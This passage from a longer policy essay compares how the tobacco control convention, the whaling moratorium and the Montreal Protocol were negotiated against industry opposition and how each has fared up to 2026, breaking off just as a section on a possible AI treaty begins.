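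Some governments also stood to lose money directly. China's state tobacco company made about a third of the world's cigarettes and provided a substantial part of the government's revenue. The agency that ran the company also regulated it and took part in negotiating the treaty. Japan's Ministry of Finance owned about two-thirds of Japan Tobacco. However, a state monopoly could benefit from the treaty's advertising ban, which would make it harder for foreign brands to take its customers.

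Tobacco-growing countries stood to lose export income. Malawi earned more than half of its export income from tobacco, and Zimbabwe also depended on it heavily. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation* compares six African countries and found that all but Malawi had joined the treaty.

But a large tobacco leaf industry did not always decide a government's position. Brazil was one of the world's biggest leaf exporters, yet its diplomats chaired the negotiations. Its economy was more varied than Malawi's and its health ministry was already strict about smoking, so tobacco growers were only one interest among many.

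### The plan to influence the treaty

American lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which makes their campaign unusually easy to follow. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 of these documents and judged 1,366 relevant to the treaty. Their article draws on 119 documents, 84 of them from BAT, so they know much more about BAT's activities than its rivals'. The documents are also better evidence of what companies planned than of whether the plans worked.

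By 1997 the industry was already planning a "comprehensive strategy" to influence whatever the UN and the WHO produced, according to *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the industry. Philip Morris hired Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, a consultancy that specialised in watching campaign groups. The consultants thought stopping the treaty was unrealistic, but believed that Philip Morris could influence its wording with help from governments that had an interest in tobacco. They also advised the company to concentrate on the later protocols, which they expected to affect it more than the convention.

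The consultants sorted governments into leaders, supporters, swing states and those likely to block or weaken the treaty. Companies then concentrated on the governments that seemed most open to their arguments. BAT's papers repeatedly name Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia as key countries.

The companies tried to involve ministries of finance, trade and justice, which cared about tax revenue and exports as well as health. Weishaar and colleagues report that the companies thought this had worked in Britain, Germany and Japan.

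Farmers made better spokesmen than cigarette companies did. The International Tobacco Growers' Association, which cigarette companies had founded and helped to fund, warned that the treaty would bring disaster to millions of people who lived by growing tobacco. In 1999 a BAT official wrote that the association should appear to work at "extreme arms length" while BAT remained in the "driver's seat". BAT hoped the growers would persuade governments to request a study of the treaty's economic effects, partly because the study would take time.

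The companies also argued that tobacco was a concern for rich countries. Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing ties to the industry, suggested bringing together academics who worked on malaria to create tension between poor countries and rich ones. "We can divide our opponents and win", he wrote. BAT's chairman, Martin Broughton, told the World Economic Forum in 1999 that developing countries' real problems were matters such as malnutrition and sanitation.

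Malnutrition was a serious problem, and a poor country's health ministry cannot do everything. But many tobacco measures cost a government little, and a cigarette tax raises money that it can spend on sanitation.

The companies also used trade law to oppose the treaty. They commissioned several legal studies of whether it would conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Most of these studies remain secret because they count as lawyers' advice. BAT also hired a public affairs firm to write simple briefing papers for ministers, which would say that the WHO's proposals "contravene articles X, Y and Z of the WTO". This wording suggests that BAT had chosen its conclusion before it knew which articles to cite. In 2002 the WTO and the WHO jointly reported that none of the proposals was inherently inconsistent with WTO rules.

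Two legal studies that BAT commissioned also accepted that the WHO had the authority to negotiate a tobacco treaty, but the company kept questioning that authority.

### A code instead of a treaty

The companies also offered governments an alternative to the treaty. Between 1999 and 2001 BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco's international business worked on Project Cerberus, a plan for a worldwide voluntary code on marketing. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes the plan's purpose as replacing the treaty with self-regulation. The companies planned for an independent body to check that they obeyed the code, and they wanted to focus attention on preventing smoking by young people.

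When the tobacco companies announced the code in September 2001, it had no independent auditor. Governments could not rely on it because the companies alone would judge their own conduct. The emphasis on young people also suited the industry because it implied that smoking was acceptable for adults. Weishaar and colleagues found no sign that voluntary measures had much effect on the treaty negotiations, although the measures seem to have helped companies gain a hearing from some national governments.

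### Did Philip Morris break ranks?

Philip Morris appeared to differ from its rivals over the treaty. It said publicly that it had common ground with the WHO and was broadly sympathetic to the treaty, while the other big companies remained firmly opposed, and this caused friction among them. In the United States, the company had also begun to say that it would accept some regulation by the Food and Drug Administration.

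Philip Morris's private conduct suggests that it had not broken with the rest of the industry, despite its public statements. It wanted to support outside groups because, in the words of one document, they could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty. It also worked on Project Cerberus with the companies it was publicly distancing itself from. Project Sunrise, its long-term plan to make smoking and the company respectable again, included befriending the more moderate members of the tobacco control movement to divide it.

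The American government's position is further evidence. Late one night in May 2001, an adviser to the Secretary of Health telephoned Thomas Novotny, the chief American negotiator, in Geneva. According to the magazine Washingtonian, the adviser ordered him to abandon positions that American negotiators had taken under President Clinton. That November Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote to President Bush that Philip Morris had asked for 11 deletions from the draft treaty and that American negotiators had gone on to seek 10 of them.

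Such a close match suggests influence but does not prove it. The Bush administration generally disliked binding international rules and might have wanted many of the same deletions anyway. Either way, Philip Morris's request for 11 deletions shows that it wanted a weaker treaty, whatever it said in public.

Philip Morris may still have sincerely wanted some regulation. It sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and a market leader can benefit from limits on advertising because they make it harder for smaller rivals to win over its customers. Mild rules might also have improved its reputation with juries. DuPont also had commercial reasons for supporting limits and asked for less than regulators wanted, but it publicly asked for a binding cap on its own product and had something else to sell. Philip Morris had no replacement for the cigarette and supported rules that would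 have let it keep selling as many as it could, so its support for the treaty looks much more like a tactic than a defection.

### The World Bank's answer on jobs and taxes

The industry's economic argument might have persuaded many finance ministers if only doctors had opposed it. But in 1999 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries and employs many economists, concluded in *Curbing the Epidemic* that tobacco control would benefit most countries' economies. Weishaar and colleagues note that the bank also supported the treaty.

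Because cigarettes are addictive, sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. The bank's economists estimated that a 10% price rise reduces sales by about 4% in rich countries and about 8% in poorer ones. A government can therefore raise the tax on cigarettes to discourage smoking and still collect more money. If a pack costs $2, half of it tax, and a 20-cent tax increase raises the price to $2.20, tax revenue would rise by about 15% in a rich country and about 10% in a poorer one.

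| | Before | After, in a rich country | After, in a poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a pack | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| Packs sold | 100 million | 96 million | 92 million |
| Tax revenue | $100 million | $115 million | $110 million |
| Left for companies and shops | $100 million | $96 million | $92 million |

On these figures, higher taxes would benefit finance ministries and hurt the industry. Companies had been courting the ministries as allies against the treaty, but the ministries had reason to support the tax increases. Smuggling would reduce the gain, since some smokers would switch to untaxed packs, but the bank's economists thought that governments would usually still benefit.

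The bank pointed out that people who stop buying cigarettes spend the money on other things, which also creates jobs, so most countries would lose few jobs or none overall. The exceptions were a few African countries that relied on exporting tobacco leaf. If a German gives up smoking, the money probably creates work in Germany rather than in Malawi. Even in those countries the change would be slow, because the world's population was growing fast enough that the number of smokers was likely to rise for years. Most growers would therefore have time to adjust.

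The industry took the report seriously and attacked it. The growers' association commissioned a hostile review, and companies hired academics to argue that the treaty would do economic damage. In WHO's *Debunking Tobacco Industry Misinformation* (2025), the treaty's secretariat maintains that many countries' experience has since proved the industry's forecasts wrong. The secretariat is not a neutral source, but its account agrees with what the bank's economists had predicted.

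The report could not end the political argument about jobs. Tobacco farmers knew that a fall in smoking threatened their farms, while people who would later find work in new restaurants would not connect their jobs to tobacco policy. The farmers therefore still had good reason to organise. But the report came from an institution that finance ministers trusted, which made it harder for them to oppose the treaty on the grounds that it would harm the economy as a whole.

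### Why the campaign did not stop the treaty

Negotiating the treaty through the WHO helped, because most delegates to the World Health Assembly come from health ministries, which bear the cost of disease and have no responsibility for cigarette sales. The tobacco companies' usual allies in government had to join the delegation or work through colleagues. The companies understood the problem and complained that the WHO was shutting them out. The forum had mattered for whaling too, since the moratorium passed easily at Stockholm in 1972 but took another ten years to get through the Whaling Commission.

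African governments also agreed on common positions and negotiated as a bloc, and the WHO's South-East Asian members did much the same. Both groups wanted a complete ban on tobacco advertising. Most of these countries had few cigarette factories to protect, and they expected the multinationals to look for new smokers among their people. Their stand undermined the claim that rich countries were forcing their own concerns on the poor, since the poorer countries wanted stricter limits on advertising than the United States, Germany or Japan did. *Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption* also credits early coalitions among the WHO's members, together with campaign groups, for the treaty's success.

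The campaign groups worked through the Framework Convention Alliance, which grew to include well over a hundred organisations. In a bulletin published at the negotiating sessions, the alliance told delegates and newspapers in their home countries which governments were weakening the text. It also gave legal and technical advice to small delegations, which might otherwise have relied on briefings from the industry. The groups needed far less money than the industry because a few dozen well-informed people in Geneva could accomplish a lot when many delegations had only one or two members.

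Lawsuits had meanwhile damaged the companies' reputation by forcing them to release documents showing that they had known for decades about the dangers of smoking while denying them in public. Brundtland appointed a committee to examine what the documents revealed about the WHO. It reported in July 2000, three months before formal negotiations began, that the companies had worked for years to undermine the organisation's tobacco programme, often through groups that appeared independent. Delegates who read the report had reason to ask who was paying for a growers' association or a think tank.

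The companies knew they had lost credibility, which is why, according to Weishaar and colleagues, they relied so heavily on others to speak for them. Disclosure therefore hurt both their original position and their use of third parties to defend it. Neither whalers nor CFC makers had faced anything similar.

There is no good way to measure how much each of these things contributed, because they happened at the same time and most of them strengthened one another. The industry also had less reason to keep opposing the treaty once negotiators had removed the parts of the draft it feared most.

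### What the opponents got in return

The World Health Assembly adopted the convention unanimously on 21 May 2003. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a medical review, reports 168 signatories, including the European Community, by the time signing closed in June 2004. The treaty took effect in February 2005.

The WHO's constitution allowed the assembly to adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. Negotiators aimed for consensus instead, because a treaty without the United States, China, Japan and Germany would have left out a large part of the industry. Reluctant governments could therefore seek weaker wording in exchange for their agreement.

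| Subject | What parties must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Ban it completely within five years | A party whose constitution rules out a ban may restrict it instead |
| Warnings on packs | Cover at least 30% of the main surfaces within three years | Covering half or more is only a recommendation |
| Smoke in public places | Protect people in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | Each party chooses its measures |
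| Taxes | Take health into account when setting tobacco policy | No minimum rate |
| Sales | Ban sales to minors | Adults can go on buying cigarettes |

The constitutional exception was partly a victory for the industry. BAT's lawyers had searched national constitutions for conflicts with the treaty, and advertising associations had argued that a complete ban would violate freedom of speech. But the conflict was real in at least the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down several limits on tobacco advertising in Massachusetts in June 2001, partly on free speech grounds. The American government therefore could not honestly have promised a complete ban. The weakness of the exception is that each government interprets its own constitution.

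Negotiators also disagreed about what should happen if a tobacco rule conflicted with a trade agreement. Many developing countries and campaigners wanted the treaty to put health first, but Russia, Turkey and others refused. The final text has no rule either way. Its preamble expresses a determination to prioritize public health, but this is a statement of purpose and does not override trade law. A company could therefore still find a government willing to challenge a strict tobacco law as a barrier to trade.

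The opponents did not win the right to make reservations, which would have let a country join the treaty while exempting itself from particular duties. The United States asked for this right until shortly before the negotiations ended, but the treaty forbids reservations. In that respect it is stricter than the whaling convention, though a government that can rely on an exception in the text has less need of a reservation.

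Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention has no trade measures against countries that stay out. These were less necessary for tobacco, because a country that reduces smoking keeps most of the benefit, as its own people live longer whatever its neighbours do.

BAT was therefore partly right that tobacco was not a "cross-border" problem. Smuggled cigarettes and televised advertising cross borders, and a small country may find it hard to resist a multinational alone. These were reasons for governments to help one another, but a country outside the treaty did not cancel out the progress of those inside. This makes tobacco an easier subject for a treaty than the industry's strength would suggest.

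According to *Heated tobacco products*, the industry had also feared that the convention might ban cigarettes, but the convention did not do so. The agreement shows that governments can adopt binding rules even when there is no substitute for the product and no real defector from the industry, but these rules required much less of the industry than a phase-out would have.

### Keeping the industry out of the room

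Article 5.3 is the convention's most direct provision on lobbying. Governments must act to protect their health policies on tobacco from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. The treaty defines the industry as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers. This leaves out growers, even though BAT had relied heavily on a growers' association.

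The article is a single sentence, and governments did not agree on guidelines for applying it until November 2008. The guidelines start from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the interests of the industry and those of public health. The eight recommendations listed by Tobacco Tactics include limiting dealings with tobacco companies and making any meetings transparent. Governments should also reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements, which would include a code like the one that came out of Project Cerberus. They should avoid conflicts of interest among officials and treat a state-owned company like any other. Treating state-owned companies this way is especially awkward for China, where the regulator and the manufacturer are effectively the same organisation.

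The ozone treaty took nearly the opposite approach and gave producers seats on its expert committees. That worked reasonably well with CFC makers but badly with methyl bromide producers, who had no replacement to sell. Cigarette companies in 2003 were in much the same position as the latter, so governments had good reason to limit their involvement.

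## How the three agreements have held up, to 2026

Whaling and smoking were already declining in much of the world before the treaties on them, so the declines that followed do not prove that the treaties had an effect. The effect of the ozone treaty is the easiest to see, because CFC sales were still growing when governments limited them.

### Whaling nearly stops, then partly resumes

The biggest drop in whaling came almost at once. In the 1985/86 Antarctic season, Japan and the Soviet Union killed 4,969 minke whales under their objections, according to the International Whaling Commission's table *Total catches*. The Soviet fleet made its last voyage in 1986/87. Japan stopped commercial whaling soon afterwards, as did Norway, which faced possible American sanctions. The table lists no commercial catches under objection from 1988 to 1992. Of the 718 whales reported killed in 1989, whalers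 took 415 under scientific permits and indigenous hunters took nearly all the rest.

Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, still under its objection. Iceland had never objected, so it left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that many members thought unlawful. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan used a clause in the 1946 convention that lets any government issue its own permits to kill whales for research. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by five campaign groups, counts 17,637 whales that Japan killed under such permits between 1987 and 2019. In 2005 the three countries together killed 1,921 whales, more than four times as many as in 1989.

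Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. In 2014 the court ruled against Japan because the programme's scientific aims did not justify killing so many whales, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024) recounts. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt and returned a year later with a new programme, which killed about 334 minke whales a season. It had averaged about 260 in the five seasons before the ruling, when protest ships obstructed the hunt. The ruling therefore stopped the hunt for one season and made Japan lower its targets, but it did not reduce the number of whales Japan killed each season after that.

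CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, had more effect on the hunt for sei whales. In 2018 one of its committees decided that Japan was breaking the convention's rules by landing sei whale meat from the high seas for commercial purposes. Japan then hunted sei whales only in its own waters, and its annual catch fell from 134 to 25.

Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019, after members again refused to lift the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling the next month. It also stopped whaling in the Antarctic, so it killed fewer whales outside the Commission than it had as a member. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 and the following Antarctic season to 307 in 2020. The government may have welcomed a way to end an expensive hunt without appearing to give in.

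The Fisheries Agency of Japan says in *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW* that it calculates catch limits using the International Whaling Commission's (IWC) own scientific method. However, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) states that the IWC has neither set nor endorsed the limits that Japan, Norway and Iceland use.

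### More quota than customers

The three countries now leave much of their quotas unused.

| | Legal position | Killed in 2025 | Quota for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | Objection | 429 | 1,641 |
| **Japan** | Not a member since 2019 | 293 | 412 |
| **Iceland** | Disputed reservation | 0 | 318 |
| **Total** | | 722 | 2,371 |

The Norwegian figures come from *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*, an article by the campaign group ORCA. The Japanese catch figures come from ORCA's *Japan's 2025 whaling season*, and most of them match the records of the Fisheries Agency of Japan. Japan's quota comes from World Animal News' *Japan's 2026 Whaling Season Underway As 412 Whales Face Slaughter* (2026). The Icelandic quota follows the advice in the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Whaling advice in 2026*.

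Norway's whalers killed less than a third of their government's quota in 2025. Ten boats took part, down from 31 in 2005. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites a 2022 poll in which only 2% of Norwegians said they often ate whale, and reports that in some years subsidies came to at least half the value of the meat. Japan had more than 4,300 tonnes of whale meat in freezers before the 2024 season, nearly three times what its 2025 season produced. These figures come from opponents of whaling, but the unused quotas support them.

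Iceland's only active whaling company, Hvalur, did not hunt in 2024 or 2025. It killed 93 fin whales in 2026, when bad weather kept its boats in port for 25 days. The quota was 150, but the company could use only 116 of it because the other 34 whales had to come from waters too far from its station (Skessuhorn, *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið*, 2026). Iceland's government wants to ban the hunt. In June it planned to introduce a bill in the autumn (Euronews, 2026), but *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026) gives the date as February 2027. Hvalur told Reuters in September that it expected to survive because earlier attempts at a ban had failed.

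### How much did the moratorium do?

Projecting the earlier decline in whaling forward can help separate, roughly, the effect of the moratorium from the decline already under way. The world's annual catch fell from nearly 70,000 whales in the early 1960s to a limit of about 14,000 in 1982, or almost 8% a year, and the projection assumes it would have kept falling at that rate.

| | Projected catch | Actual commercial and scientific catch |
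|---|---|---|
| 1989 | about 8,000 | 415 |
| 2025 | about 440 | 722 |

On these figures, the whaling industry would have collapsed anyway, and the moratorium brought that collapse forward by decades. Without the moratorium, whalers would have killed about 126,000 whales between 1986 and 2025. They killed about 50,000, so it spared roughly 75,000.

The true number is probably higher, because Antarctic minke whales were still plentiful in 1986 and the fleets could have kept hunting them as long as people wanted the meat. Schneider and Pearce's argument that economics saved the whales seems more persuasive for the years before 1982 and for the present than for the late 1980s.

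The moratorium may be partly responsible for today's weak demand. CITES banned international trade in whale products to match the Commission's rules, so Norwegian and Icelandic whalers can export only to the few countries that also hold reservations to the ban. Japanese and Norwegian children have also grown up eating little whale meat.

### Hobart, 2026

The 1982 decision called for a review by 1990, which the Commission never finished. Members accepted a scientific method for setting catch limits in 1994 but could not agree on inspection, and they gave up in 2006. The zero limit has stayed in place because changing it takes three-quarters of the votes.

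The latest challenge came at the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the draft on the last day. The campaign group OceanCare attributed the withdrawal to strong opposition from other members, and said that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the Commission's budget.

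Even a successful resolution would not have lifted the moratorium. That would take a three-quarters majority, which is 67 votes if all 89 members take part, so 23 votes could block it. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic needed the same majority and fell short at Hobart, as it had at several earlier meetings.

Antigua and Barbuda and St. Lucia were among the small states that joined and helped pass the moratorium in 1982. Whaling nations have since found allies in the same way. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes a July 2024 meeting of African fishing ministries at which members that owed the Commission money hoped Japan would pay their fees so that they could vote again. Open membership can help whichever side recruits harder, but the side that won first has the advantage because overturning the moratorium also takes a three-quarters majority.

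### The ozone layer and the CFCs that should not have existed

The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel reported in its 2022 assessment that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls. It expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The recovery is slow because CFCs already in the air last for decades, and some for a century.

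*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) used an atmospheric model to estimate that the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065 if CFC production had grown by 3% a year. The estimate overstates what the treaty achieved, because the United States and some other countries would probably have restricted CFCs without it. But the American government's figures showed that one country's cuts would have made little difference to the final loss.

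Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but not perfect. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that someone seemed to be making CFC-11 again. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, yet its concentration in the air was falling much more slowly than expected.

The reasoning works like a bank balance. Sunlight destroys a roughly known amount of CFC-11 each year, so scientists can work out emissions from measurements of the air:

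*emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air*

In round numbers close to the real ones, if sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year and the amount in the air falls by only 50,000, then 50,000 tonnes must have been emitted. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators can explain that much. If the annual fall then shrinks to 37,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 63,000. Montzka and colleagues estimated an increase of about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. Old equipment was an unlikely cause, because its leaks should have been slowly declining. Differences between monitoring stations suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

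Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, which also campaigns against whaling, then approached Chinese foam manufacturers. In July 2018 the group reported that 18 companies in 10 provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to show that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because many other parts of the world have little monitoring coverage.

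China inspected foam factories, closed illegal producers and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their pre-2013 level. The illegal output was probably several times larger than the extra emissions, because most of the chemical stays in the foam for years. It was still small compared with the million tonnes a year that the world used in 1986.

The episode shows that cheating can happen even after substitutes are widely available, because a buyer may prefer the banned product if it is slightly cheaper and the risk of being caught is low. The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and scientists measuring the air, rather than treaty inspectors, discovered the problem. They could detect it because CFC-11 released in Shandong eventually reaches a monitoring station in Hawaii.

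### Kigali: the chemical industry supports another limit

Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, the substitute that Pielke put at the centre of his account, traps more than 1,000 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries must cut them by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% in the 2040s, so some use can continue. Scientists estimated that the cuts would avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. More than 160 countries have joined the amendment, and from 2033 those that have not will face restrictions on trading HFCs with members.

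Most of the American industry supported the amendment. Its main lobby was the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which DuPont had helped set up in 1980, under another name, to fight CFC rules. Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont had split off in 2015, owned important patents on HFOs, a newer family of coolants that do much less harm to the climate. Unusually for an industry, it told senators that a limit on its own products would create jobs. A study it had commissioned predicted that joining would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022.

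Oye and Maxwell's "Stiglerian" case fits Kigali even better than it fits the original treaty. In 1987 DuPont still needed years to develop its substitutes, whereas car makers were already using an HFO before governments met in Kigali. The American vote also required few new cuts, because Congress had already ordered almost the same ones in a 2020 law. Kigali therefore shows that an industry with a patented replacement will help to restrict the old product, but it is weaker evidence on whether a treaty can cause a replacement to be developed.

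### Two studies of the tobacco treaty

About 1.2 billion people used tobacco in 2024, or one adult in five, according to a WHO report of October 2025. Smokers buy roughly 5 trillion cigarettes a year and spend about $800 billion on them, including tax. Tobacco is still one of the world's largest consumer industries, more than 20 years after governments adopted a treaty against it.

The share of people who use tobacco has nevertheless fallen. The WHO expected a drop of 27% between 2010 and 2025, just short of governments' voluntary target of 30%. GSTHR (2025), a briefing from a project that promotes safer nicotine products, calls the treaty ineffective and says countries missed the target by a considerable margin. It points out that the number of users fell only from 1.3 billion in 2005 to 1.25 billion in 2022. But the world's adult population grew by about a quarter in those years, so the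 share of adults who use tobacco fell much more than the number of users did.

*Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control and change in smoking prevalence in 126 countries* (2017) examines whether the treaty's policies work. Gravely and colleagues counted how many of five measures each country had put in place at the strictest level between 2007 and 2014: high taxes, smoke-free public places, large warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. They compared these counts with changes in smoking between 2005 and 2015. The average smoking rate across the countries fell from 24.7% to 22.2%. Each additional strict measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after adjusting for income, region and membership of the treaty.

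Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*. They used cigarette consumption data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which accounted for more than 95% of the world's consumption. They projected the pre-2003 trend forward and looked for a change after governments adopted the treaty. Worldwide, they found no significant change in the rate of decline. In rich countries, the average adult smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than projected, while in poor and middle-income countries the average adult smoked over 500 more.

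Gravely and colleagues studied the effect of strict measures, while Hoffman and colleagues studied the effect of the treaty. Suppose that each strict measure reduces smoking by one percentage point, and that the average country adopted one every five years both before and after 2003. Gravely and colleagues would correctly find that the measures work. Hoffman and colleagues would also correctly find no break in the trend, because countries would have adopted the measures without a treaty.

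The studies also measure different things. Gravely and colleagues looked at the share of people who smoke and gave small countries the same weight as large ones. In a world total of cigarettes, China accounts for nearly half. Chinese incomes rose quickly after 2003 and people could afford more cigarettes, so their increased buying could hide a real effect elsewhere. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that tobacco companies may have shifted their marketing to poorer countries as rich ones became stricter. That would be a harmful side effect of the treaty, but rising incomes could produce the same pattern.

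Neither study is conclusive. Governments may find it easier to pass strict laws where smoking is already falling, which would make the measures in the first study look more effective than they are. The second study uses 2003 as the starting date for every country, although the treaty did not take effect until 2005 and many governments took years to act on it.

*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control in 171 countries* (Paraje and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from changes after countries ratified, that the treaty led to about 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people quitting over a decade. If so, it has done some good, but 26 million people is equivalent to only about 2% of the world's tobacco users.

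The treaty has had the clearest effect on what it directly regulates. The WHO counted 9 countries with large picture warnings on cigarette packs in 2007 and 110 in its 2025 report. The treaty sets no minimum tax, and taxes have changed less, though they probably reduce smoking more than warnings do. Robert Beaglehole and Ruth Bonita, both former WHO employees, wrote in *The Lancet* in 2022 that the treaty was "no longer fit for purpose", especially for poor countries.

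### Are e-cigarettes a substitute?

More than 100 million people now use e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine without burning tobacco. The treaty's members disagree about whether to treat them as a way to quit smoking or as the tobacco industry's next product.

The case for encouraging e-cigarettes rests on good evidence that they help people stop smoking. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review regularly updated with funding from Cancer Research UK, reports that about 8 to 11 in every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes succeed, compared with about 6 in 100 who use patches or gum. GSTHR reports that smoking in Britain, where health officials recommend switching, fell from 24% in 2005 to 10.8% in 2025, while vaping rose to 10%.

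The British figures are weaker evidence than the trials, because Britain also raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking in pubs. Australia restricts e-cigarettes heavily and also has very low smoking rates, though many Australians buy e-cigarettes illegally.

Opponents worry most about teenagers. The WHO estimates that at least 15 million children aged 13 to 15 vape, and many of them might never have smoked. Cigarette companies also own several of the biggest vaping brands. Philip Morris International now earns about 40% of its revenue from products other than cigarettes, and in 2021 its chief executive urged the British government to treat cigarettes like petrol cars, whose sale the government planned to ban. A company with a replacement to sell has reason to call for limits on the old product, as DuPont did in 1986. But Philip Morris International is not known to have campaigned for a treaty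 to end cigarette sales, and it still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year.

Funding raises doubts about both sides of the argument. GSTHR receives a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, which Philip Morris International founded and funded for years under the name Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. GSTHR says the funder had no role in its briefing. On the other side, the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg has committed $1.6 billion to tobacco control since 2005, by GSTHR's count. His foundation paid for the WHO's 2025 report on the tobacco epidemic and supports many of the groups that want strict rules for e-cigarettes, including the University of Bath researchers behind the Tobacco Tactics website. Unlike a cigarette company with sales at stake, Bloomberg does not profit from the outcome if the rules pass, but groups that depend on one donor may still be slow to question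 that donor's opinions.

### Two conferences without a decision

The treaty's members tried to settle the rules for newer nicotine products at their tenth conference, in Panama in February 2024. They could not agree on how to proceed and postponed the subject to the eleventh, in Geneva in November 2025.

*'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that the members considered two rival drafts there. Brazil wanted governments to take further steps against nicotine addiction. St. Kitts and Nevis, which also co-sponsored the whaling resolution a year later, offered a text closer to the industry's view. After many hours of debate, the members postponed the question again, to a conference in Armenia in 2027. They also failed to agree on a ban on plastic cigarette filters. They did adopt non-binding decisions to encourage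 larger tobacco control budgets, legal action against the industry and consideration of "generational" bans, which forbid sales to anyone born after a certain date.

Campaigners blamed tobacco companies for the deadlock. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation that Bloomberg helps to fund, called the make-up of some national delegations "a bit out of control". Industry influence is a plausible explanation, given the companies' plans in the 1990s to work through friendly governments. But members also disagree in good faith about e-cigarettes, and any serious disagreement can cause deadlock when they seek consensus, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten a timetable by majority vote.

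GSTHR complains that the conferences exclude anyone with a link to tobacco companies while admitting governments that own them. China's state company sells 46% of the world's cigarettes, and Japan's government still owns over a third of Japan Tobacco. The complaint is fair, but admitting private companies is unlikely to make the conferences less dependent on the industry.

### How much of each activity stopped

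| | Earlier level | Recent level | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Just over 1 million tonnes used in 1986 | Close to zero, apart from exempt uses and illegal production | About 99% |
| **Commercial and scientific whaling** | About 14,000 whales allowed in 1982 | 722 killed in 2025 | About 95% |
| **Tobacco** | 1.3 billion users in 2005 | 1.2 billion users in 2024 | About 8% |

CFC production has fallen by the largest percentage, and the ozone treaty is also the most likely of the three agreements to have caused the decline, because production was rising when it began. Whaling has fallen by almost as large a percentage, but much of that decline would eventually have happened without the moratorium, and the remaining whalers are limited mainly by demand. Tobacco has declined far less, even when measured by the share of adults who use it, which has fallen by about a quarter since 2010.

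The tobacco treaty never required anyone to stop smoking, so its low figure does not mean that countries broke the rules. Even a small effect on smoking can save many lives. Tobacco kills roughly 8 million people a year, so a treaty that eventually prevented 1% of those deaths would save about 80,000 lives a year.

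## AI, 2023 to 2026: who would lose from a binding limit

The losses from an AI treaty, like those from the three older agreements, would depend on what it forbids. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but developers carried on. Two later proposals are much stricter and would hurt different people at different times.

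### Two proposals with the same aim

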